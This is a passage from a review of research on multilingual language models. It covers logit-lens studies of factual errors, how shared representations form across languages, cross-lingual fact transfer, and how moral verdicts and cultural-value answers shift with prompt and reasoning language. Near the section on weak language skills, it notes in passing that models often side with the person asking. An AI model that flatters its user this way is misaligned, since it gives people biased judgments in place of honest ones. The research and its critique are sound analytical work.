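Factual questions make it easier to see what happens in the last layers, because the right answer is known and the same in every language. When asked in Chinese for the capital of Canada, Llama-2 answered 多伦多 ("Toronto"), although the logit lens showed "Ottawa" in the middle layers. Wang, Adel and colleagues (2025) argue in *Lost in Multilinguality* that many inconsistencies between languages arise this way.

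They tested the smallest Llama-2 model in 12 languages and a small BLOOM model in seven, on up to 2,619 facts such as capitals and continents. At each layer, they recorded how highly the lens ranked the right answer, both in the language of the question and in English. In Llama-2, which has 32 layers, both versions of the answer rose in the ranking from about layer 12. From about layer 28, the English version fell while the version in the question's language kept rising.

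The researchers then looked at questions that a model answered correctly in English but wrongly in another language. The right answer still rose in the middle layers, and in individual cases its English form often ranked first. In the last few layers, a wrong answer in the question's language overtook the right one.

Wang and colleagues tested whether they could recover the right answer by replacing the end of the model with a single linear step, $Wh + b$. They fitted the step separately for each language, using questions the model had answered correctly, so that it learned from successful conversions. In Llama-2, the step mapped the state at layer 30 directly to the final output. Average accuracy rose from 71.5 to 76.1 percent in Llama-2 and from 43.2 to 51.7 percent in BLOOM.

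These gains support the view that the last layers cause some of the errors, but replacing those layers with a linear step removes only about a sixth of Llama-2's errors and slightly less of BLOOM's. The last layers may cause a larger share, since a linear step is a crude replacement for them, but the experiment doesn't show that they cause most of the errors.

Another of their tests fits the explanation badly. If the right answer is present before the conversion, reading it with the lens and running it through a translation program should produce the right answer in the question's language. This worked in only 14 percent of cases for Llama-2 and 16 percent for BLOOM. Wang and colleagues blame the translation program. The lens may also often show only a fragment of the answer, or the answer may be less clearly formed at that point than the Ottawa example suggests. The linear step does better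 because it uses the whole state and not just the top word.

In *The Translation Barrier Hypothesis*, Bafna, Li and colleagues (2025) found a similar problem when they asked models to translate single words across 108 language pairs. They used the lens to check whether the right concept had appeared in the intermediate layers. In a significant portion of the failures, it had, but the model didn't express it in the target language. This was especially common for languages with little training text.

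Such failures are a reason to be cautious about applying the factual results to moral verdicts. A model may have learned few Chinese names for foreign cities, but the Chinese words for "right" and "wrong" appear very often in its training data. If its verdict changes between English and Chinese, a missing word is unlikely to be the reason.

Training a model to give consistent answers may also change more than the final conversion. In *PolyFact*, von Rad, Arts and colleagues (2026) built a set of 60,000 facts in 12 languages and trained two models with a reinforcement-learning method that pools rewards across languages. They associate this training with less language specialisation inside the models, which is consistent with more shared representations. Continued training on parallel texts was less reliable, helping monolingual models slightly but harming multilingual ones.

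## How shared representations form during training

Pretraining teaches a language model to predict the next token, which doesn't require "house" and the Spanish "casa" to share a representation. Researchers have proposed several reasons why sharing develops anyway. Translated or mixed-language documents might link the languages directly. Limited capacity might favor storing each concept once rather than separately for each language. Texts in different languages might also have enough structure in common for sharing to develop, since people everywhere write about much the same world. The role of translated text is the easiest to test, because researchers can remove that text and train again.

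### Training without translated text

Shao, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *The Role of Mixed-Language Documents for Multilingual Large Language Model Pretraining*, trained models with 1.35 billion parameters on English web text paired with German, Spanish or French, with and without the documents that mixed two languages. These documents made up about 2 percent of the total. Without them, translation quality fell from 22.3 to 9.8 on BLEU, which measures overlap with reference translations, and the model often wrote English when asked to translate into German. Reasoning and comprehension scores hardly changed.

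Similarly, the model's internal states aligned whole sentences almost as well without the mixed documents, but matched single words less precisely. For each sentence, the researchers checked whether its translation had the most similar state in the other language. In the middle of the network, this was true for 93.7 percent of sentences with the mixed documents and 92.5 percent without them. For single words, the figure fell from 68.7 to 55.1 percent. Without the mixed documents, the model translated "kids", for example, with the German word for "family". Restoring only the translated documents brought the BLEU score back to 20.2, while restoring the much more numerous documents that switch between languages without translating brought it only to 12.4.

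Leino and Tiedemann (2026), in *On the limited utility of parallel data for learning shared multilingual representations*, reached a similar conclusion for two unrelated languages, English and Finnish. They trained four models with between 0 and 5 percent translated text, and the two languages ended up about equally similar in the middle layers of all four. Translated text may have sped up alignment early in training. Their web text could still have contained stray translations, which is less of a concern for the filtered text that Shao and colleagues used. But all the languages in both experiments use the Latin alphabet, so shared names and similar words may have helped align them. English and Chinese might not align as easily.

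### Limited capacity

Riemenschneider and Frank (2025), in *Cross-Lingual Generalization and Compression*, argue that a model first stores concepts separately for each language and then merges them as it runs short of capacity. They examined checkpoints of BLOOM saved during training. For each of 200 concepts, such as "earthquake" and "joy", they identified the 500 neurons in each language whose activity best predicted whether a sentence contained the concept. Early in training, these sets overlapped little between languages. By the end, two languages shared about a sixth of these neurons on average, mostly in the middle layers.

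They also tested what the neurons do by giving the smaller BLOOM model an empty prompt and setting the "earthquake" neurons found in Spanish text to their typical activity for that concept. At training step 10,000, the model mainly wrote Spanish text about earthquakes. At step 400,000, it still wrote about earthquakes, but mostly in English. The neurons still represented the concept but had become much less specific to Spanish. The switch to English fits the evidence that many models default to English output.

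This is what we would expect from compression, but Riemenschneider and Frank did not vary the models' capacity while holding everything else fixed, so it remains a conjecture that models share representations because they are short of room. Lindsey and colleagues found more sharing in Claude 3.5 Haiku than in a smaller model, which seems to count against this conjecture, since a simple version of it predicts less sharing in larger models. The explanation could still hold if larger models also have to learn much more, leaving them just as short of room.

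Models can keep language-specific neurons even as they merge concepts across languages. In Leino and Tiedemann's models, the number of these neurons fell at first and then rose for the rest of training. Some neurons may come to represent concepts across languages while others specialise in recognising or producing one language. The BLOOM results fit this explanation. By the end of training, the language was harder to identify from the early and middle layers, but about as easy as before from the last ones.

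### Early sharing in EuroLLM

Körner and colleagues repeated their concept-patching experiments on 26 checkpoints of EuroLLM. Even at early checkpoints, translations from concepts averaged across languages were usually no worse than the model's ordinary translations. Concepts taken from English alone gave at most modestly better translations. The researchers conclude that separate concept spaces for each language did not form long before the shared one.

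This appears to conflict with the language-specific phase in BLOOM, but EuroLLM's checkpoints may be too far apart to tell. EuroLLM was trained on 4 trillion tokens, so 26 evenly spaced checkpoints would be about 150 billion tokens apart. In Leino and Tiedemann's models, similarity between languages began to rise within about 10 billion tokens, so EuroLLM could have gone through a language-specific phase before its first checkpoint.

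Languages that made up more of the training text generally connected better to the shared concepts. Frequency mattered for individual concepts too. The model translated common words correctly early in training, but under patching it almost never got some of the rarer ones right. Many errors were near misses, such as "dress" for "skirt", which suggests the model had a rough version of the concept before it could produce the exact word.

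In the last tenth of training, translation improved most for languages with less data. By then the developers had replaced English-centred translations with texts aligned across many languages, and Körner and colleagues think this helped. But the developers raised the share of high-quality text from 9 to 34 percent at the same point, so the cause is uncertain. Patched accuracy is also an imperfect measure of sharing, since some of the gains came from words like "avocat" and "tour" rather than better translation.

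### Models trained with little or no English

*Tracing Multilingual Representations in LLMs with Cross-Layer Transcoders* tests whether the shared space depends on English, using small models trained from scratch. Four of them have 12 layers and were trained on English, German, French, Arabic and Chinese, with English ranging from 90 to 20 percent of the text. Another was trained on equal amounts of the other four languages and no English, so it should lack a shared space if that space depends on English.

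The researchers analysed the models with cross-layer transcoders, in which a feature detected at one layer can contribute directly to the MLP output of that layer and every later one. If $h_\ell$ is the vector that enters the MLP at layer $\ell$, the activity of the features there is

$$z_\ell = \text{ReLU}\left(W_{\text{enc}}^{\ell} h_\ell + b_{\text{enc}}^{\ell}\right)$$

where ReLU sets negative values to zero. The transcoder then approximates the MLP output at layer $\ell'$ as

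$$\hat{m}_{\ell'} = \sum_{\ell \le \ell'} W_{\text{dec}}^{\ell \to \ell'} z_\ell + b_{\text{dec}}^{\ell'}$$

For each feature, they calculated how evenly its activity was spread over the languages, using the entropy formula that Tang and colleagues applied to neurons. A high value means a feature is active across many languages. The average was low in the early layers, rose in the middle and fell towards the output, whatever the share of English. The model without English showed the same curve, peaking at layers 5 and 6.

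The researchers also drew attribution graphs, which trace the features that lead to a particular word. On prompts such as "Winter, spring, summer, and autumn are the four", the middle layers contained dense clusters of features shared between languages. Near the output, the model relied on a few features that were active on at least half of all tokens in one language. Replacing these with another language's features made the right word in the other language much more likely, but making it the top prediction usually took further adjustments. For articles and similar words, the model relied on largely language-specific features throughout.

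The results support the claim that sharing requires neither English nor a dominant language, which is narrower than the researchers' conclusion that the shared space is a property of the architecture. Their 4-layer models, trained on simple stories, did not show the rise in the middle layers, so depth seems to matter. The training mix matters too, since the overlap between other languages' features and English features rose from 77 to 84 percent as the share of English grew.

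To study why the models still do better in English, the researchers trained a model further on Arabic, Chinese or German and compared its features before and after. The largest changes were in the late layers, where features that promote words in the chosen language became stronger. The researchers also found a problem with the tokenizer, which split many Arabic words into small fragments even though it had been trained on equal amounts of all five languages. The model used its layers up to layer 3 to put these words back together.

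On this account, weaker languages reach the shared space later and have weaker connections from it to the output. This is plausible, but the features that improve with extra training did not necessarily cause the original errors. The largest model in the study also has only about a billion parameters.

### Shared neurons across model generations

Chen and colleagues compared 20 released models from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families. They identified the neurons related to each language by the effect of removing them, much as Zhao and colleagues did, and counted a neuron as shared if it was related to all six languages tested. Among models of similar size in the same series, newer generations had more shared neurons relative to the rest. This ratio correlated with scores on multilingual tests, with an average correlation of 0.92.

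To measure importance, they switched off each group and recorded the rise in perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text. For language $\ell$, the importance of the shared neurons is

$$\text{Imp}_\ell = \frac{\Delta \text{PPL}^{\ell}_{\text{shared}} \,/\, |N_{\text{shared}}|}{\Delta \text{PPL}^{\ell}_{\text{exclusive}} \,/\, |N^{\ell}_{\text{exclusive}}|}$$

A value of 1 means that a shared neuron matters as much as an "exclusive" one. Early models such as Llama-1 and Qwen1.5 had values close to 1. In the Qwen2.5 models, removing the shared neurons did far more damage than removing the exclusive ones.

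Chen and colleagues go well beyond the evidence when they interpret the trend as the emergence of abstract thought. Neurons needed to process any kind of text would also count as shared, and removing them would impair performance in every language even if they did no abstract reasoning. The label "exclusive" is also misleading, because it includes neurons that matter for five of the six languages. And released models differ in their data and design, so comparing generations can't show how sharing develops within one training run.

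In a small training experiment on Llama-3.1-8B, where shared neurons were especially important, training only those neurons raised the average score on multilingual math problems by 0.3 points, while training the exclusive neurons raised it by 4.0. In a 3-billion-parameter model, training the shared neurons helped more. This fits the idea that the larger model's shared neurons had less left to learn.

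### When a fact becomes available in another language

A model can represent two languages similarly and still fail to use a fact in one language after learning it in the other. *Tracing Multilingual Knowledge Acquisition Dynamics in Domain Adaptation* (2025) reports that further training on English biomedical text raised accuracy on reworded English questions by 22.1 points, but on Japanese questions by only 3.6. Training on Japanese text had a similarly small effect in English.

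Gaber, Dolev and colleagues (2026), in *Why Pretraining Fails to Share Cross-Lingual Knowledge*, measured such transfer from the start of training. They invented 2,048 facts, such as that a company called Cultramive sells silver-plated bicycles, and inserted each one a controlled number of times in each language. If $N_A$ and $N_B$ are the numbers of mentions in languages A and B, they modelled accuracy in A as

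$$\text{acc}_A = \alpha + \beta_A N_A + \beta_B N_B$$

and calculated $100 \times \beta_B / \beta_A$. A score of 10 percent means that ten mentions in language B help as much as one in language A. They averaged the scores for the two directions. For models with 360 million parameters, some of the results were:

| Training languages | Value of a mention in the other language |
|---|---|
| English and Arabic | 0.9% |
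| English and Russian | 1.9% |
| Two copies of English with separate tokens | −2.6% |
| The same, with 20% of each pair's embedding shared | 8.6% |
| The same, with 50% shared | 82.7% |
| English and Arabic, with Arabic words mapped to English ones | 12.6% |
| The same, with a shuffled dictionary | 3.0% |

The experiment with two copies of English is the clearest test of whether common structure is enough for facts to transfer. The copies had the same grammar and meanings and differed only in their token numbers. Yet essentially no facts transferred between them, and the small negative score is probably noise. The result was the same when both copies used identical texts apart from the invented facts, and when the model had 7 billion parameters. The model had learned similar geometry for the two vocabularies without matching each word to its copy.

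For English and Arabic, the larger model did somewhat better, at 5.9 percent. Real languages share names, numbers and loanwords, which could act as anchors that the two copies of English lacked. But shared tokens also have to correspond in meaning. When Gaber and colleagues replaced Arabic words with their English translations and kept the Arabic word order and grammar, transfer rose. Most of the gain disappeared when they shuffled the dictionary so that the words no longer matched, and writing Arabic in Latin letters did not help. These models were trained on modest amounts of text for their size, so the figures may understate transfer in commercial models.

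In *Beyond the Rosetta Stone*, Blum, Filippova and colleagues (2025) studied when facts learned in one language transfer to another. They trained tiny models, with about 2 million parameters, on facts about where and when people were born and died. Their two artificial languages used different sentence templates but the same names, cities and years. All the models recalled facts almost perfectly in the language they had learned them in. In the other language, accuracy ranged from 40 to 100 percent.

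What separated the good models from the poor ones was whether they formed a common representation early in training. Blum and colleagues measured this with a unification score,

$$\text{Unification} = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\text{sim}(X, Y)}{\text{sim}(X, X)}\right]$$

where $X$ and $Y$ are sets of internal states for the same fact in the two languages, and sim is their average cosine similarity. The score had a correlation of 0.97 with accuracy across languages.

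They found that models tend to keep languages apart when the language is both informative, meaning that it helps predict the content, and extractable, meaning that it is easy to recognise. For example, language is informative when Spanish texts mention Spanish cities more often. To test the first condition, they added new facts so that every city and year appeared equally often in both languages. Transfer improved, even when no fact appeared in both. Transfer got worse when they added the same facts to whichever language already mentioned that city or year more often. To test the second condition, they made the languages harder to tell apart by using single characters as tokens and writing everything in lower case. Transfer was better than when one language was in capitals. On this view, translated text helps partly because it makes the language less useful for predicting the content.

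Oji, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Probing Factual Knowledge Transfer with Training Data Interventions*, studied transfer between two real languages. They continued training an English model on Persian text from which they had removed every sentence that mentioned the subjects of their test questions. When the wrong answers were plausible, the model could use only a small part of its English knowledge in Persian. Facts about Iran and the Persian-speaking world hardly transferred at all, and their subjects were also far rarer in the English text. The facts that did transfer from this group were mostly about subjects that English texts mention often.

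### Content that languages treat differently

These results suggest that moral and political content may be harder to unify than ordinary facts. In Blum and colleagues' experiments, a person's birthplace is the same in both languages, so the language stops being useful for prediction once the model has learned the fact. But if Chinese texts defend parental authority more often than English texts do, the language still helps predict the verdict after the model has extracted the story's meaning. The Chinese script also makes the language easy to recognise, so both conditions for separate representations would be present. Blum and colleagues note that language can be a useful guide when the right answer depends on the culture.

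If this is correct, a model's judgments should differ most between languages on questions that the training texts treat differently, and agree where the texts agree. This pattern would make the core-difference account more plausible without establishing it. Training only requires the predicted words to depend on the language, and a model could meet this requirement by changing a shared judgment in its last layers. The assistant training after pretraining could also alter the result. Researchers could test the inference by repeating Blum's experiment with two artificial languages whose texts express different judgments of the same acts, and finding the layer at which the model's verdicts separate.

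## How moral judgments change with the language of the question and of the reasoning

In the paternity-test dilemma, the model's verdict reversed when both the story and the reasoning changed from English to Chinese. The reversal could therefore come from how the model read the Chinese story or from how it deliberated in Chinese. Li and colleagues also tested mixed cases, with the story in one language and the reasoning in the other, which separate these two explanations. In this dilemma, the verdict followed the language of the reasoning, whichever language the story was in.

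### Separating the story from the reasoning

The experiment used 847 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a personal conflict and ask whether they behaved badly, and 1,048 dilemmas from a Chinese benchmark, which the researchers rewrote in the same first-person form. Language models translated the Reddit posts into Chinese and the Chinese dilemmas into English. A system prompt, an instruction that comes before the user's text, told the model which language to reason in. The model then judged whether the writer had acted wrongly. Nine of the 13 models completed all four combinations of dilemma language and reasoning language. Gemini 2.5 Flash and o4-mini did not reason in Chinese even when instructed to, and the other two models produced no separate reasoning.

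Let $Y(s, r)$ be the percentage of dilemmas in which a model condemns the writer when the story is in language $s$ and the reasoning in language $r$. The effects of the two languages are then

$$\Delta_{\text{story}} = \tfrac{1}{2}\Big(|Y(\text{zh},\text{en}) - Y(\text{en},\text{en})| + |Y(\text{zh},\text{zh}) - Y(\text{en},\text{zh})|\Big)$$

$$\Delta_{\text{reasoning}} = \tfrac{1}{2}\Big(|Y(\text{en},\text{zh}) - Y(\text{en},\text{en})| + |Y(\text{zh},\text{zh}) - Y(\text{zh},\text{en})|\Big)$$

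Ernie 4.5, a model from the Chinese company Baidu, shows how this works. It condemned the writers of the Reddit posts at these rates:

| | English reasoning | Chinese reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| English story | 54.9% | 33.7% |
| Chinese story | 57.4% | 30.9% |

Changing the story's language moves the rate by 2.5 or 2.8 points (about 2.7 on average), while changing the reasoning language moves it by 21.2 or 26.5 points (about 23.9 on average).

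Ernie is the extreme case. Averaged over the nine models, Li and colleagues report a shift of 7.2 percentage points for reasoning language and 3.5 for story language on the Reddit dilemmas, and almost the same figures on the Chinese ones. For Claude Sonnet 4, both effects on the Reddit dilemmas were below 3 points. Averaging the rates that the paper lists for each model gives different figures. For reasoning language and story language respectively, they are 11.3 and 7.2 points on the Reddit dilemmas, and 6.2 and 2.0 on the Chinese ones. Reasoning language has the larger effect in both sets of averages, but the reported ratio of two to one is only approximate.

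Most models became more lenient in Chinese, though four of the 13 became harsher. On average, the models condemned the Reddit writers in 39.6 percent of cases when everything was in English and in 33.7 percent when everything was in Chinese. Reddit users had condemned 53.6 percent of the writers, so even in English the models were more lenient than the users.

### Average severity and single verdicts

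These percentages describe how harsh a model is overall, which can stay the same while many single verdicts change. The table compares the reported shifts with the share of verdicts that flipped when only one of the two languages changed, averaged over the nine models:

| | Reddit dilemmas | Chinese dilemmas |
|---|---|---|
| Shift in overall severity, reasoning language | 7.2 points | 6.9 points |
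| Shift in overall severity, story language | 3.5 points | 3.3 points |
| Verdicts flipped by reasoning language | 17.8% | 13.1% |
| Verdicts flipped by story language | 18.3% | 16.1% |

So the story's language flips single verdicts at least as often as the reasoning language does. Its flips go in both directions and largely cancel. Flips from a change of reasoning language are more one-sided. In a closer analysis of eight models, switching from English to Chinese reasoning flipped 19.3 percent of verdicts, and 67.9 percent of these flips went from condemning the writer to excusing them. The net shift towards leniency is therefore

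$$19.3 \times (0.679 - 0.321) \approx 6.9 \text{ points}$$

The finding that the language of reasoning matters about twice as much as the language of the question therefore applies to average severity, but not to whether the answer to a single dilemma would have been different in another language.

Some of the flips may have little to do with language. The researchers ran each prompt once, with randomness switched off, and do not report testing how many verdicts change when someone rewords a story in the same language. Changing both languages together flipped about 22 percent of the Reddit verdicts, only slightly more than changing one alone. This suggests that many of the same dilemmas are sensitive to either change, and they could be close calls that any rewording would flip.

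### What else the instruction changed

The instruction to reason in Chinese, "You are a native Chinese speaker who thinks exclusively in Chinese", changed the language but also invited the model to play a Chinese person. In a follow-up with 30 stories and three models, Li and colleagues told the models to answer in Chinese but keep the moral standards they would use in English. The share of verdicts that differed from the English ones fell from 50.0 to 36.7 percent for Ernie, from 28.6 to 25.0 percent for Qwen3, and from 11.5 to 7.7 percent for Claude. The role seems to account for some of Ernie's shift. The drops for Qwen3 and Claude amount to about one story each, which is too few to show anything.

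The models also didn't always follow the instruction about which language to reason in. Six of the nine reasoned in English at least 94 percent of the time when told to. In this group, changing the reasoning language shifted severity by 5.2 points, and changing the story language shifted it by 3.5. DeepSeek-R1, Grok 4 and Ernie followed the instruction less often, and their shifts were 10.7 and 3.1 points. The overall two-to-one ratio between the effects is therefore largely due to the models that followed the instruction least.

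By the researchers' count, Ernie never switched to English reasoning on the Chinese dilemmas. Yet on the Chinese versions of these stories, it condemned 43.6 percent of the writers with the English instruction and 31.5 percent with the Chinese one. If Ernie reasoned in Chinese both times, the language of the reasoning can't explain this gap. The cause must be the instruction itself, or perhaps the language of the final answer, which the instruction also set.

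The length of the reasoning is another confound. Chinese reasoning had only about a quarter as many characters as English reasoning. Much of this difference is because a Chinese character carries more meaning than a letter, but the models may also have deliberated less. Lenient verdicts tended to come with shorter explanations, so part of the leniency could reflect less deliberation rather than different norms.

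Translation could matter too, because the models that translated the stories had instructions to adapt them to Chinese culture where appropriate. In one post, YouTube clips became posts on Xiaohongshu, a Chinese social network. In another, a sister-in-law who "lives at home" became one who "lies flat" there, slang for giving up on striving, and a reader might well judge her more harshly for that. To check, Li and colleagues repeated the Reddit experiment with Google Translate and eight of the models. Reasoning language still had the larger effect, at 7.8 points against 3.4, so the choice of translator doesn't explain that result. But the drop in severity between all-English and all-Chinese prompts shrank from 5.6 to 2.6 points, though the difference between these two estimates could be chance.

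### Whether the verdict follows the written reasoning

Reasoning in Chinese rather than English could change a model's verdict by changing its arguments, or by leading it to a different conclusion from much the same arguments. Li and colleagues examined this with 13,017 pairs of outputs. In each pair, the same model judged the same story in the same language, once with English reasoning and once with Chinese. They scored the similarity of the two reasoning texts and, separately, that of the short explanations of the verdicts.

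Across all pairs, 19.3 percent of the verdicts flipped. The rate was 14.5 percent in the quarter of pairs with the most similar reasoning, and 2.9 percent (32 of 1,092) among pairs that ranked high on both scores. The researchers conclude that language affects verdicts both through the arguments and in the step from the reasoning to the verdict. Flips become rarer as the texts become more alike, so the arguments matter, and the remaining flips would fit an effect on that last step.

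The 2.9 percent figure is weaker evidence than it appears, because explanations justify verdicts, and explanations for opposite verdicts are therefore unlikely to be very similar. The 14.5 percent figure is more informative, because the pairs were selected by their reasoning alone. But a high similarity score does not mean that the arguments are the same. Two long deliberations about the same family quarrel can agree on nearly everything except the sentence that decides the verdict. A more conclusive test would be to give a model the same reasoning in two faithful translations and compare the resulting verdicts.

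These comparisons cover only the written reasoning, which Li and colleagues warn is not the model's internal computation. They don't show how the model represents the dilemma while it writes, or whether its verdict was determined before it began writing.

Xu and Zhang (2026), in *Language of Thought Shapes Output Diversity in Large Language Models*, changed the reasoning language without giving the model a role to play. They kept both the question and the final answer in English. To set the language in between, they started the model's reasoning with a translation of "Okay, the user is asking", and the model mostly continued in that language. They then asked multiple-choice questions from the World Values Survey, a long-running international survey of values, and collected 15 answers to each. The table shows how widely the answers spread over the options, scaled so that 0 means all 15 were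 the same:

| Model | English reasoning | English, with a request for variety | Question in 15 languages | Reasoning in 15 languages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 40.0 | 52.7 | 52.0 | 59.0 |
| Qwen3-14B | 31.6 | 38.0 | 45.1 | 48.4 |
| Qwen3-32B | 40.1 | 53.4 | 46.1 | 50.4 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 52.3 | 54.7 | 67.2 | 73.3 |

In all four models, changing the reasoning language produced more varied answers than translating the question did. This supports the view that the reasoning language has its own effect, even when the user never sees the reasoning. The effect isn't unique to language, though, since asking Qwen3-32B for variety in English produced more varied answers than changing its reasoning language did.

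A wider spread also doesn't show that reasoning in Chinese leads to answers that Chinese people would give, since random errors would widen it too. In a separate test on open-ended questions, Xu and Zhang found more variety for languages where the model's internal states were further from those for English. Variety was high for Hebrew, for example, and low for Chinese. The model may reach different ideas in the high-variety languages, or its behaviour in them may just be less consistent.

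### Similar reasoning with different verdicts

A model could become more lenient because it cares about different things in Chinese or because it applies the same priorities less strictly. To distinguish these, Li and colleagues had five language models score how far each of several moral concerns, such as harm, equality, loyalty and authority, figured in a story. They then fitted the verdicts with

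$$\ln \frac{P(\text{condemn})}{1 - P(\text{condemn})} = \beta_0 + \sum_d \beta_d\, m_d$$

where $m_d$ is a story's score for concern $d$. The coefficient $\beta_d$ shows how much that concern affects the verdict, and $\beta_0$ is the model's baseline severity. The order of the coefficients stayed much the same between languages, with an average rank correlation of 0.88. The baseline moved more, and on the Reddit dilemmas, changing the reasoning language moved it about twice as much as changing the story's language. The researchers therefore describe the models as applying the same priorities more leniently in Chinese.

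Their conclusion also states that reasoning language activates genuinely different moral frameworks, which is hard to reconcile with this. The evidence is a few cases they selected because the verdict flipped and the moral emphasis changed a lot. In one, a woman asks her sister and brother-in-law, who are staying with her after losing their home, not to shower together. The English answer criticises her for imposing a needless rule on guests under extreme stress. The Chinese answer defends her right as a homeowner to set rules. The regression is better evidence of what usually happens, but it describes the average dilemma. A change that affected only quarrels about family loyalty, for example, could leave the order of the coefficients unchanged.

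*One Model, Many Morals* also finds that reasoning differs less between languages than verdicts do. It tested 13 open models, with 2 to 70 billion parameters, in Arabic, Chinese, English, Hindi, Russian and Spanish. On dilemmas translated from English, the models' verdicts differed from their English ones 18 percent of the time in Spanish, 20 percent in Russian and 21 percent in Chinese. Li and colleagues found similar flip rates with different models.

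The researchers then had a Llama model read the explanations written by one of the 13 models, Qwen3.5-27B, and rate how strongly each of ten ethical theories influenced them. Utilitarianism, which judges actions by their consequences for everyone's well-being, was rated the most influential in five languages, while in Hindi it was deontology, which judges actions by duties and rules. The reasoning steps were also similar across languages. In most explanations, Qwen3.5-27B identified the problem and applied an ethical principle, but it very rarely considered asking others for advice.

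The experiment's design partly explains this agreement. Many of the prompts specified which theory to use, and one Hindi prompt described the model as an expert in utilitarian ethics. Because the instructions were equivalent in every language, the explanations would probably mention the same theories even if the model's uninstructed answers differed by language. The Hindi exception is also uncertain because it comes from a single model, whose Hindi explanations were shorter than those in other languages and contained fewer words with moral connotations.

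The study found less agreement on which considerations go with which verdict. In the translated dilemmas, wording about care and harm predicted whether the models would permit an action in four of the six languages. In a set of dilemmas written separately in each language, people's ratings of how much care matters to them did not predict the models' choices in any language.

### Weak language skills or different values

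A model that misreads a dilemma in Hindi can give a different verdict in Hindi even if its values are the same in every language. The set of dilemmas written separately in each language helps to distinguish misreading from a difference in values, because speakers of that language gave the reference answers. If models adopted the values of each language's speakers, they should agree with those speakers about equally well in every language. But in *One Model, Many Morals*, the models' agreement scores, where 1 is perfect agreement, were 0.75 in English, 0.63 in Spanish, 0.62 in Chinese, 0.57 in Russian, 0.47 in Arabic and 0.32 in Hindi.

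The Hindi score looks more like a breakdown than a different morality. It is a weighted F1, which measures how accurately and completely a model identifies each of the two possible answers, then averages the results. If both answers are correct equally often, a model that always gives the same answer gets an F1 of 0.67 for that answer and 0 for the other, for an average of 0.33. The models scored about that in Hindi. This doesn't prove that they always gave the same answer, but a model with coherent values that differed from those of Hindi speakers on only some questions would probably score higher.

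The effect of model size also suggests that the differences between languages reflect competence, though not consistently. In the Qwen3.5 family, performance improved much more in Arabic and Hindi than in English between the smallest and the largest model, as expected if the small models struggled with these languages. In the Gemma 4 family, however, the 26-billion-parameter model did worse in Arabic and Hindi than some smaller models. Both families officially support all six languages.

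Limited competence in a language is a less convincing explanation for differences between English and Chinese. Chinese companies built four of the nine models that Li and colleagues tested in all conditions, so these four presumably understand Chinese well enough to follow the Reddit dilemmas. Yet their judgments flipped on 16 to 37 percent of the dilemmas between all-English and all-Chinese prompts.

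The direction of the change also rules out the simplest kind of misunderstanding. Suppose a model condemns a share $p$ of the writers in English. In Chinese, it fails to follow a share $\varepsilon$ of the stories and condemns the writer in those cases with probability $q$. Its rate of condemnation in Chinese is then

$$(1 - \varepsilon)\,p + \varepsilon q$$

which differs from the English rate by $\varepsilon(q - p)$. If the model guessed with a coin flip, $q$ would be 0.5. Since the average rate in English was about 0.4, guessing would have made the models harsher in Chinese, but most became more lenient. Misunderstanding could still explain the shift if models tend to side with the writer when they are unsure. This is possible, since models often side with the person who is asking.

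The answers about the shower suggest that the model may instead understand the story and apply the same values in each language, but assume a different setting. The Chinese answer added that bathing together can cause awkwardness in Chinese family culture. Nothing in the original post places the family in China, so the model apparently inferred this from the language. Similarly, when a moderator deleted all controversial threads from an online forum, the English answer called this censorship, while the Chinese answer pointed out that social media management in China emphasises a clean online environment. A person with fixed values might also judge the same act differently in two countries, because the act affects people differently in each.

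One could test this by saying that the family lives in Ohio or in Chengdu, and asking each version in both languages. If the verdict then depended on the place and not the language, the original difference would have come from an assumption about the setting. Nobody seems to have done this for moral dilemmas, but surveys of cultural values have compared the effect of the prompt language with the effect of naming a country.

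### Prompt language against a named country

The prompt language affects models' survey answers. *Cultural Value Differences of LLMs* (Zhong, Yun and Sun, 2024) found that models expressed fairly consistent values within one language but could express different values when asked the same question in Chinese and English. Model size also mattered, more than model family did. *Cultural Alignment in Large Language Models* (2025) found that fine-tuning Llama 2 in different languages changed its answers to cultural questions.

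Language is a crude cue to culture, however. *Cultural Bias and Cultural Alignment of Large Language Models* (2023) points out that countries with different values share languages such as Arabic, English and Spanish. It recommends naming the culture in the prompt instead of relying on the prompt's language, which also works for people who write in English but don't want American values in the reply.

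Luther and Brown (2025), in *DeepSeek's WEIRD Behavior*, compared the two approaches for the United States and China. They gave six models from OpenAI and DeepSeek the 24 questions behind Hofstede's six cultural dimensions, in English and Chinese, with and without an instruction to answer as someone from one of the two countries. If $d_k$ is a score on dimension $k$, the distance between a model and a country is

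$$D = \sum_{k=1}^{6} \left| d_k^{\text{model}} - d_k^{\text{country}} \right|$$

The distances to China, added up over the six models, were as follows:

| Prompt | Total distance to China | Change from plain English |
|---|---|---|
| English, no country named | 1,350 | |
| Chinese, no country named | 1,145 | −15.2% |
| Chinese, answering as a Chinese person | 1,059 | −21.5% |
| English, answering as a Chinese person | 948 | −29.8% |

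Naming the country in English reduced the models' distance from China about twice as much as switching to Chinese did, and more than making both changes together. Even with the country named in English, the models were further from China than they were from the United States when asked in English with no country named, where the total distance was 655. DeepSeek-V3 and V3.1 were closer to the United States than to China under all six kinds of prompt, although a Chinese company made them.

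These figures depend on some debatable choices. To get models to respond, Luther and Brown changed questions about the respondent into questions about "the average person", so the answers may show what a model believes about people in general rather than which values it would apply itself. To imitate a population, they drew 20 sets of answers from each model at a very high randomness setting, but these are not equivalent to answers from 20 people. Researchers also add a constant to each dimension to bring its scores into a range from 0 to 100. The Hofstede data don't include the constants used for the country scores, so Luther and Brown had to choose their own, and a different choice would have given different distances.

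Rigouts Terryn and Bulté (2026), in *LLMs and Cultural Values*, reached a similar conclusion from far more data. They put 63 questions from the Hofstede survey and the World Values Survey to ten models in 11 languages, and collected 332,640 answers. Naming a country's culture in the prompt brought the answers closer to those of its people than prompting in its language did, and doing both worked no better than naming the culture in English. Whatever the prompt, the models' answers stayed closest to the values of the Netherlands, Germany, the United States and Japan. The models gave fairly neutral answers on most topics and progressive ones on some, such as social tolerance.

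An earlier version of the study, *LLMs and Cultural Values* (2025), describes how easily such surveys can mislead. When models were not told to answer as a human, they switched between answering as a person and as a machine. Asked how important leisure is, GPT-4 sometimes chose "very important" and sometimes chose "not at all important" on the grounds that an AI needs no leisure time. The researchers excluded prompts without this instruction from their comparison of values, but most earlier studies had used such prompts. A model could therefore seem to express different values in two languages just because it answers as a machine more often in one of them.

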